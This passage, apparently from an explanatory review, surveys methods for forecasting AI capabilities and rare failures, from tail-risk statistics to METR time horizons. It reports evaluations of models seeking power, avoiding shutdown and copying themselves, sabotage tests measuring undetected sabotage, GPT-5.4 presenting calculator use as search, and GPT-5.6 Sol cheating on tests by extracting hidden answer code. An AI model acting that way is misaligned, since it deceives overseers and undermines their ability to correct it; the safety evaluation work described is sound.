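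Howe also examined saved versions of larger models that other developers had released, with up to about a billion weights. In three model families, the previous-token head appeared before induction or was already stronger when the first signs of induction appeared. This supports the view that the previous-token head develops first, but the saved versions were too far apart in training to test the timing of individual runs.

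The study is a preprint by a single author, who did all the work on one graphics card and kept the public record of predictions in a personal repository instead of with an independent body. It covers one ability in tiny models, and other researchers had already worked out the mechanism behind that ability. Howe is open about most of these limits and reports several failed predictions along with the successes.

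Extending the method to a dangerous ability would be much harder. Nobody knows which internal mechanisms a model needs to plan a cyberattack, for instance, and many different ones may work. Developers of the largest models also cannot afford 30 runs to measure the delay, let alone more in which they deliberately prevent the ability from forming. They could measure the delay in smaller models instead, but any stopping rule based on it would then depend on the assumption that the delay carries over to the full system.

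### Fine-tuning small models on the task

A developer who does not know the mechanism can try to make the ability appear early by fine-tuning small models, which means training them further on examples of the task. Snell and colleagues did this in 2024. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, their fine-tuned models began to succeed at a higher training loss, and so at a smaller scale, than models given only a few examples in their prompts. With more fine-tuning data, even weaker models began to succeed.

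To forecast when larger models will succeed without fine-tuning, Snell and colleagues fit the formula

E = k(ln D)^α + c,

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples, E is the loss at which models begin to beat chance, and k, α and c are fitted numbers. They then reduce D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. Suppose models begin to succeed at a loss of 2.2 with 10,000 examples, 2.1 with 1,000 and 2.0 with 100. Continuing the pattern to 10 examples gives 1.9. A scaling law for the loss then tells the developer roughly how much compute a model needs to get there.

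Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to models with 3 billion weights and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tests, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the loss at which the ability actually appeared. They then left out the strongest of the small models to see how far ahead the method could predict.

| Test | Reach (factor in training compute) |
|---|---|
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 4.3 |
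| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 |

A forecast counted as successful if it was within a generous margin of 0.1 of the correct loss. On the previous section's example loss curve, lowering the loss by 0.1 from its value at 10²² operations takes about 4.4 times as much compute, a larger increase than the method can forecast across. Many of the actual errors were much smaller than 0.1, but a developer who needs to know whether the next model will cross a threshold would want a stricter test.

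Snell and colleagues also tried the method on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems that Meta's Llama 2 models almost never solved. They predicted that a model of the same kind would begin to succeed at about 325 billion weights, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The largest Llama 2 model had 70 billion, so they could not check the prediction.

The researchers do not know why fine-tuning a small model helps forecast the abilities of larger ones. Fine-tuning may speed up a change that larger models go through anyway, or it may bring out an ability that the small model already has. The second possibility would matter for safety even if the forecast were wrong, because anyone with access to the model's weights could fine-tune it in the same way. If a developer plans to release the model openly, the fine-tuned score therefore measures present danger as well as providing a clue about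 the next model.

Van Adrichem and colleagues use hints for the same purpose, without changing the model's weights. Their method had a reach of 1,000 on GSM8K, compared with 3.9 for fine-tuning, although the two studies used different models and different standards of success. Snell and colleagues had suggested that high-stakes forecasts might need a reach of about 1,000.

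## Predicting rare behaviour at deployment from a limited number of tests

Some of a finished model's failures are too rare to appear in testing but almost certain to occur once millions of people use it. Developers therefore try to predict how often such a failure will occur, or how many times people will use the model before it does.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a model passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure. If its true chance of failing each test is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^1000, which is about 5% when p is 0.003. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model fails no more than about 3 times in 1,000. For n tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is close to 3/n.

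At that limit, the model would fail about 3,000 times in a million uses. It might also never fail, and the test results are consistent with both. Showing that it fails less than once in a million uses would take about three million tests without a failure.

The calculation assumes that each test is drawn independently from the mix of queries that users will send. Suppose testers write 100 queries and reword each one ten times, and all ten versions always succeed or fail together. These count as only 100 tests, so the upper limit on the failure rate is 3% instead of 0.3%. The mix matters because a model may fail on only one kind of query. If 1% of real queries are about drug doses and none of the test queries are, the model could pass every test and still fail on all the drug-dose queries, which is 10,000 failures in a million uses.

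Neither condition holds in practice. Testers write variations on a few ideas and often choose queries because they are difficult. Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that small differences in a query's wording, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

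Testers learn little from even a well-chosen query if they send it only once, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it chose words partly at random and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the least likely of the five to give harmful answers, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

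Another model judged the answers, and there were so many that even rare mistakes matter. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would have a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 10,000 harmless answers to a safe request. Olmo's low figure suggests that the judge made this mistake much less often, at least on Olmo's answers.

### Forecasting the most dangerous query

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the small probabilities behind these occasional failures to forecast larger probabilities. For each test query, it estimates the probability p that the model will produce the behaviour of concern. This can be done by sampling many answers or, for a particular sentence, by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to each successive word. The estimate can show how close the model is to failing even on a query that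 has never caused a failure.

They then convert each probability into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

The score rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities, which would otherwise all sit next to zero. Only the ten highest scores go into the forecast. With 1,000 test queries, about 1 query in 1,000 reaches the highest score, 2 in 1,000 reach the second highest, and so on. Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the logarithm of this fraction,

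ln(fraction of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b,

and extend it to the score that only 1 query in n should exceed. This is the forecast for the most dangerous of n queries. Reversing the transformation, p = e^(−e^(−ψ)), turns it back into a probability.

The table shows an invented example in which testers have measured the first two rows and the line supplies the others.

| Number of queries | −ln p for the most dangerous query | Score ψ | Probability p |
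|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | −2.77 | 0.00001% |
| 1,000 | 8 | −2.08 | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | 4 | −1.39 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 2 | −0.69 | 14% |

Each tenfold increase in queries halves −ln p. The formula that Krajewski and colleagues use for test scores follows the same pattern, with training compute in place of the number of queries.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of only three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores belong to the Gumbel type, for which the line is straight far enough into the tail. They support this assumption by analogy with scaling laws but do not prove it, so the evidence for the method is how well it forecasts.

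An average failure rate would hide the danger that the method is meant to find. The average is the same whether each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, or one query has a 10% chance and the rest have none. In the second case, a test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of missing the dangerous one, in which case the testers would estimate a failure rate of zero. Anyone who discovered that query could send it repeatedly and cause a failure once every ten attempts on average.

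### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues studied two groups of behaviours. In the first, the model gave information about making or handling 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In the second, it chose to seek power, avoid being shut down, or copy itself or important information elsewhere. They tested the second group with multiple-choice questions under many sets of standing instructions, like those companies give a model when they build a product on it.

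For the dangerous substances, the researchers used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The longest forecasts covered almost 1,000 times as many queries as they were based on. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250, because ordinary queries mostly determined the curve's shape.

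The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If the average error was calculated over the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. Larger tests made the forecasts more accurate. With 1,000 queries, the average error was a factor of 16 to 29, depending on how far ahead the forecast reached.

The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. It is encouraging that the method tends to err on the safe side, but a third of its forecasts would still give a developer false confidence.

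The method did better at forecasting how many queries would be reliably dangerous, meaning their probability exceeded a chosen level such as 50%. At most a few test queries, and often none, had reached that level. Its average error was a factor of six or seven, while the bell curve was off by a factor of at least 2,000.

Most of these results concern the probability of one exact sentence or keyword, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The average error was only a factor of 1.5, partly because the probabilities were large and had less room to vary. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any query would have more than a 50% chance of success.

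A deployment can also be dangerous even if each query is very unlikely to cause a failure. If 100,000 queries each have a 0.003% chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 95%. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk for up to 500,000 queries from a test of 1,000 queries, again with much smaller errors than the bell-curve forecast.

The forecasts are sensitive to chance because they depend on only ten queries. In the invented example, if the most dangerous of the 1,000 test queries had a probability of 0.012% instead of 0.034%, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall from 14% to 6%. The test may also be too small to reach the part of the tail where the line is straight. Jones and colleagues expect their method to work for billions of queries, but a billion is 10,000 times as many as 100,000, and they did not check any forecast at that scale.

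### Measuring very small probabilities

Estimating p takes many samples when p is small. Angell and colleagues reduce the number needed with importance sampling, which draws answers from an unsafe version of the model and corrects for the difference between the two models. They create the unsafe version by altering the original model's internal activity so that it refuses less often.

Suppose the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer 10% of the time and the original gives it 0.01% of the time. Each appearance of that answer counts as one thousandth of a failure. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, it should appear about 50 times, for a total of 0.05 failures, and dividing by 500 gives the correct 0.01%. If the testers had sampled the original model 500 times, they would have had a 95% chance of never seeing the answer.

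Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. In principle the correction removes all bias, but an estimate from a limited number of samples can still be wrong. If the original model gives a kind of harmful answer that the unsafe version rarely gives, testers will probably miss it and underestimate the risk.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model rather than the unsafe version. They periodically shift effort to half-written answers that the model's internal activity suggests are more likely to end in the failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and describes breaking a rare event into a series of less rare ones. For example,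 a one-in-a-million event could consist of six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous step has happened. Testers can measure each step with far fewer samples than the whole event would need.

### Many attempts at the same task

A user who fails once can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

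1 − (1 − p)^k.

The average of this quantity over a set of tasks is called pass@k. It depends on how p varies between tasks, which a small test may barely reveal. The next table compares two cases in which p averages 1%. In the first, p is 1% for every task. In the second, p follows a beta distribution, a flexible type of distribution for quantities between 0 and 1.

| Attempts per task | Tasks solved if p is always 1% | Tasks solved if p varies around 1% |
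|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 50% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 91% |

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) explains why the usual ways of extrapolating such results go wrong. The most common method is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of pass@k against the logarithm of k. Ordinary line-fitting assumes that the points are independent and equally noisy, but these points all come from the same attempts and some are noisier than others. The relationship may also be linear only at values of k larger than the test covers. Some of the resulting forecasts exceeded 100%.

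An earlier alternative sorted the tasks' measured success rates into bins of unequal width and fitted a beta distribution to the bins. The binning gave too much weight to very low probabilities, so the forecasts for large k were consistently too low. If the task is getting a model to do something harmful, such forecasts understate the risk.

Kazdan and colleagues also use a beta distribution, but fit it directly to the numbers of successes and attempts. The resulting beta-binomial distribution allows for the randomness of small counts. A task with no successes in ten attempts could be impossible, or it could have a 5% success rate and have produced no successes by chance, and the fit accounts for both possibilities.

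They also change how testers allocate their attempts. Each new attempt goes to the task with the fewest successes so far, with ties going to the task with the fewest attempts. The hard tasks determine the forecast. Testers learn little from finding out whether attempts at an easy task succeed 25% or 75% of the time, since a user with 1,000 attempts will solve it either way.

Kazdan and colleagues tested the combined method on programming problems, mathematics problems and attempts to make models misbehave, using records of 10,000 attempts per task. Its forecasts were the closest to the true values across models and datasets, and for some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of that of the other methods.

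In an experiment with artificial data, most of the improvement came from the new fit rather than from concentrating attempts on hard tasks. With 256 attempts spread evenly over 64 tasks, the older beta method had a typical error of about 17 percentage points in predicting success after 1,000 attempts. The new fit reduced this to 0.4 points, and concentrating attempts on hard tasks reduced it further to about 0.2. However, the artificial data suited the new fit because the success rates came from a uniform distribution, which is a beta distribution. Concentrating on hard tasks also helps little when nearly all tasks are hard, as they would be in most tests of a well-protected model.

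### From single interactions to a year of use

A forecast of a model's failure rate does not establish what rate is too high. Duvenaud described this problem in a 2024 talk, *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, about sabotage tests he had helped develop at Anthropic. His team had first tried to set thresholds for separate skills, such as hacking, planning and manipulating people, but could not defend any particular combination of levels.

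The team instead measured what happened in single interactions, such as how often a model led someone to a worse decision and how suspicious the person became. They used these statistics to simulate hundreds of thousands of interactions over a year-long deployment. They then worked backwards to find the level of performance in a single interaction that would make the whole year too dangerous.

To illustrate the last step with invented numbers, suppose each attempt at sabotage has a 1% chance of succeeding unnoticed and a 4% chance of being discovered, and the developer withdraws the model after the first discovery. Over a long deployment, the chance of at least one success before discovery is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If the developer will accept only a 5% chance, discovery must be at least 19 times as likely as success. With a 4% chance of discovery, the threshold for success is about 0.2% per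 attempt.

The threshold also depends on how many successful acts of sabotage it takes to cause serious harm. If it takes three, the original model has only a 0.8% chance of completing them before it is discovered. Duvenaud acknowledged that the tests were still "toy" in an important sense and did not settle where the thresholds should be. He also asked whether they measured the ability to wait for the right moment, which may be the hardest part of a large attack. A model that waited would not have the constant success rate that this example assumes.

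In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues simulate deployments at OpenAI with real conversations. They take conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove everything after a randomly chosen user message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then counts how often the replies show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they run the same grader on real replies to check the forecast.

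This approach largely solves the problem of matching the mix of queries, at least for the types of conversation it includes. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one. It was more useful when behaviour changed, and its forecast was closer than that assumption for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5.

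The largest error was an underestimate, which is the unsafe direction. Williams and colleagues predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4 using its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, but the real rate was 35.2. They trace most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, including the tools available to the model. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

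The method cannot measure behaviour that occurs less often than about once in 200,000 messages. If people send a billion messages a day, a failure just rarer than that would still occur almost 5,000 times daily. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and correcting for this afterwards, which would combine their realistic queries with the methods for estimating small probabilities.

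### Users who adapt and failures that cluster

Jones et al. and Kazdan et al. both leave out users who learn from their failures. Suppose a user's first attempt to misuse a model has a 0.1% chance of success. With 50 independent attempts at that same chance, the probability of at least one success is about 5%. If the user instead learns enough from each failure to raise the next attempt's chance by 0.1 percentage points, that probability is 73%. Testers who measured only first attempts would see the same 0.1% in both cases.

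The queries can change even if no user is trying to cause harm. People bring new kinds of work to a more capable model, and developers connect it to new tools. Old conversations contain few examples of these uses, so replaying more old conversations does not help much. Extreme-value forecasts have the same weakness, because the highest scores among old queries are weak evidence of the highest scores among new ones.

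Failures may also occur together, for example because a successful trick spreads online, a developer changes the instructions given to every copy of the model, or copies influence one another. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during a single model's deployment than between successive models, although changes to the models' instructions may explain some of this.

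Suppose people use a model a million times a day and it fails once per million uses on average. If the failures are independent, a 100-day trial will almost certainly reveal some. If they all happen on one day in every thousand, about 1,000 at a time, the trial has a 90% chance of revealing none. Testers who saw none and treated the 100 million uses as independent would set the upper limit at 3 failures per 100 million uses, about 33 times lower than the true average. Because the failures cluster by day, the testers have only 100 independent observations, so they can conclude only that the chance of a bad day is no more than about 3% on any given day.

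## Predicting when a capability line will be crossed from successive models

AI companies release more capable models every few months. A forecaster can score each one, fit a trend to the scores, and estimate when the trend will reach a chosen capability line. This method needs no access to weights or training records, and it works across models from different companies, trained in different ways. But it assumes that compute, training methods and everything else behind the trend will keep improving at the same overall rate.

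Ordinary test scores are hard to extrapolate far ahead because they level off near 100%. Forecasters therefore prefer measures with no upper limit, such as the length of task a model can complete.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a research non-profit, rates models by how long people take to do the tasks the models can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works, and models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

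According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve,

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t,

where t is the human time, p is the model's chance of success, and α and β are fitted numbers. At the 50% horizon the left side is zero, so t = 2^(α/β).

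If β is 0.6 and the 50% horizon is two hours, the curve gives the model a 77% chance of success on half-hour tasks and a 23% chance on eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is 24 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon. For tasks of a given length, a line set at 80% success therefore takes more than two more doublings of the horizon to reach than a line set at 50%.

The curve averages results over many tasks. METR measured a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a model could be completely reliable at one dangerous task while succeeding at only half of all tasks of that length.

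The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. The human times come from people new to each project, who probably take longer than someone already familiar with it. METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the others.

### Combining many tests into one index

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses item-response theory, a method also used to score school exams, to estimate each model's ability and each test item's difficulty together from the pattern of successes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that this breadth leaves the index without an outside unit, such as human working time, to give its points a meaning.

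Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, among the models METR has measured, the index tended to rise by about five points with each doubling of the 80% horizon. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that METR's 80% horizons have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Together these figures imply that the best score on the index rises by about 14 points a year.

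The index can remain usable when one test becomes too easy, because other tests still separate the models. As with other test scores, though, no known value of the index marks danger.

### From a trend to a date

If the horizon doubles every D days, the time it takes to grow from H₀ to H is

D × log₂(H/H₀).

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Suppose the line is at 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. To reach it, the horizon has to grow 13.3-fold, or 3.7 doublings. METR's update to its method (2026) gives three doubling times, which differ in how far back the data go.

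| Models included in the trend | Doubling time (days) | Months to reach 160 hours | Predicted crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 24 | February 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 | 16 | June 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 | 11 | January 2027 |

The choice of fitting window thus changes the predicted date by 13 months, but would change it by three and a half months if the capability line were only one doubling away.

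A longer window includes more models, so one unusual model affects the trend less, but it also includes years when developers used different methods. AISI starts its trend in late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. A change in methods is a better reason for choosing a window than how well the line fits. A cautious forecaster would plan for the earliest of the three dates.

The starting point is uncertain too. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. With a doubling time of 131 days, the crossing would be 21 or 22 months away if the starting point is 5 hours, and less than six months away if it is 66 hours. Extending a line fitted to many models reduces this problem, because one poor measurement has less effect on the line.

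Changing the tests can also change the trend. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although most of the models were the same. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty from the old ones. With the old doubling time, the predicted crossing would have been 20 months away instead of 16.

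Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor may not always require the same gain in ability either. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks from the results of 26 models and compared it with how long the tasks take humans. Difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but outside that range it rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than the one from 30 minutes to five hours.

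Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they are concerned that as tasks get longer, difficulty may level off again or rise unusually steeply. If 20-hour and 160-hour tasks turned out to be almost equally hard for models, a small improvement could take a model past the whole range, and the crossing would come much earlier than the trend predicts.

### When the tests run out of hard tasks

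Testers can place a model on METR's scale only if they have tasks that it fails as well as tasks that it completes. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which is why the upper end of its interval is so high. METR later put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and in May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The 160-hour line in the worked example is ten times that limit, so nobody could use this suite to confirm that a model had crossed it.

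Near the top of the range, the result can also depend heavily on how testers score a few tasks. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

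GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated these attempts. The gap is at least 4.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress even on the fastest of the three trends. The model would be 3.8 doublings short of the 160-hour line at the lower estimate and well past it at the higher one.

The Decoder reports that METR considered neither figure reliable and did not think the model was far ahead of its rivals. How cheating should be scored depends partly on which danger is being tested. A model that finds the answer to a programming task in a hidden file has shown some of the skill needed to break into computer systems, even though it hasn't shown that it can write the program.

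METR has since turned to other tests. In September, METR (2026) examined Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a competition to train a small language model quickly and a test of judging conceptual arguments. In November, it published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

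The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, says that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement. For example, when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Longer tasks can extend the scale, but a forecaster must now also decide which kind of task matters for the threshold.

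### How earlier extrapolations fared

METR's first published trend can be used to test the method. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that models' time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and put the horizon of models such as OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. At that rate, the horizon would have reached about five hours by February 2026, ten months after o3's release. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, was 12 hours, although the lower end of its confidence interval was five. Underestimating the horizon is unsafe because models could cross a capability line earlier than predicted.

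METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that the doubling time might already have shortened to four months in 2024. Extrapolating at that rate would have given a predicted time horizon of about ten hours.

AISI's estimates for cyber tasks changed even faster. AISI tests whether models can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, and measures the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and then two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends.

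Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes on these tasks. Reaching eight hours would take 4.9 doublings. That would happen at the end of 2028 if the horizon doubled every eight months, or in August 2027 if it doubled every 4.7 months. By spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was completing all six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt.

Six tasks is a small sample, and AISI had measured human times for only a few of them. AISI states that its fitted curve is not a prediction, but anyone who had used it to make one would have dated the crossing more than a year too late.

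AISI had checked that no single model determined the trend. Leaving out any one model gave a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That narrow range reflected how well the past models agreed with one another, but did not indicate that the next two would depart from the trend. AISI did not know whether those two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, and its longest task, at 12 hours, was too short to measure them properly.

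Some forecasts have instead been too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, described a rapid takeoff in which models could complete software tasks lasting months by late 2026. Naam compares this with records of real work inside AI companies, from which he estimates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The scenario overestimated these lengths more than a hundredfold. An estimate of METR's horizon from the Epoch index is almost nine hours, which is 33 times the OpenAI figure but still far below the scenario.

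*AI 2027* predicted a gap between test tasks and real work, because people who know a project well finish its tasks faster than the newcomers in METR's tests. Naam cites estimates that this accounts for up to a tenfold difference. The rest of the gap probably arises because real work is messier than a test with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

Naam also argues that progress on real work is much slower than the trends imply, but this depends on the success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March 2026 and 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

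A logistic curve drawn through each month's two figures, using the middle of each range, gives the following horizons.

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doublings in seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 1.4 |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 0.4 |

The curves are rough, since each rests on only two points, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. They still show how both sides can cite the same company's records. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the rate on METR's tests, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The 50% horizon matters more when attackers can try repeatedly, and the 80% horizon matters more when every step of a harmful plan has to work.

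### How sparse testing delays detection

Even when a crossing has been forecast, testers have to measure models to detect it, and they do not measure every model. METR warns that its published list is not a complete record of the most capable systems. In August 2026 the list had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. If horizons double every four months and testers measure only once every eight months, a model can be almost two doublings past a line before anyone finds out.

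The choice of tests can cause a delay even when testers examine every model. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model this mathematically. They place danger on a single scale, y, and assume that testers estimate a system's danger from the most dangerous thing they detect it doing. Tests have a detection rate, r(y), which can be high at some levels of danger and low at others. Testers will miss the crossing of a threshold y* by a system whose true level is y with probability

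exp(−∫ r(u) du),

where the integral runs from y* to y. If the rate is a constant k, this is e^(−k(y − y*)). Just past the threshold, the chance of missing the crossing is close to 100%, because hardly any of the tests that could reveal it apply yet. It falls as the system becomes more dangerous and more tests apply.

In their examples, the threshold is at level 5 on a scale that ends at 10, and systems advance one level per time step. Detection rates of 2 and 0.5 reproduce the published results for good and weaker testing. In the last two rows of the table, the rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody had the resources to build harder tests.

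| Detection rate up to level 6 | Detection rate above level 6 | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Average delay when detected (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | almost 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 8% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 9% | just under 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 41% | 1.27 |

The average delay is shorter in the fourth row than in the second only because it leaves out the crossings that testers never detect. Bova and colleagues find that if the threshold lies in the range with few tests, the chance of missing it exceeds 80% even when testing at lower levels is good.

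Putting all the effort into testing for the most dangerous levels does not work well either, because testers have little idea how dangerous systems are until those systems reach that range, which may already be past the threshold. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the effort between tests near the current level of ability and tests well above it.

Their model also shows how the estimates become biased. If the detection rate k is constant, the estimated danger settles about 1/k levels below the true level, which is half a level for good testing and two levels for weaker testing. If k drops, the gap widens, and a forecaster who fits a trend to the estimates will think progress is slowing when the tests are actually missing more of it.

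The numbers are invented, and real dangers do not fit neatly on one scale. The model also leaves out false alarms, so it can underestimate danger but not overestimate it. But the drop in the last two rows of the table resembles the one in METR's suite, which has 31 tasks of eight hours or more and only five of 16 hours or more. METR's fitted curve can extend past its longest task, where it can overestimate a horizon as well as underestimate it.

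### Why the trend might hold or break

Horizons have grown exponentially since 2019, even as developers greatly changed how they train models. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) takes this clear trend as a sign that METR is measuring something real. METR found that an exponential fitted its original data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and it reports no sign of a slowdown. It also found similar exponential growth in other domains, though at very different task lengths. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project considered METR's measure the best available for extrapolating to very capable systems.

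AISI's doubling times of 4.7 months for cyber tasks and 4.2 months for METR's software tasks are also close, although the two organisations wrote their tests separately. This makes it less likely that the trend comes from a peculiarity of one test suite. The agreement is weaker evidence about the future, because both organisations test many of the same models. If developers ran short of money, chips or ideas, both trends would probably slow together.

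Much recent progress seems to depend on rising inputs. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, which finds that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration at Anthropic. Spending cannot grow faster than the economy forever, so a trend that relies on this must eventually slow. But it could accelerate first if AI speeds up AI research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that a METR study found progress at Anthropic to be very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI.

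Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm. METR's original tasks all had automatic scoring, so they came from the area where this training works best.

In some fields, the time a task takes humans is also a poor guide to how difficult it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier studies that found only a weak link between human time and AI success in video understanding and in a broad range of economically useful tasks. Forecasters therefore cannot simply apply the software trend to those fields.

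Trends in time horizons are therefore more useful for predicting some dangers than others. A program can check whether a model has broken into a computer system, so the cyber trend is fairly direct evidence about that skill, at least against undefended test systems. Helping a novice through months of laboratory work depends on judgement, physical skill and slow feedback, so a doubling time measured on software tasks gives little reason to expect models to reach that capability on any particular date.

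## Measuring how close AI research is to sustaining its own acceleration

Forecasts that extrapolate from past trends would fail badly if AI research began to drive its own acceleration. AI systems already write code and run experiments for the companies that build them, and better systems help more. If this feedback passed a certain threshold, progress would keep speeding up even without more staff or chips. Two papers from 2026 give formulas for this threshold, and its value is 1 in both.

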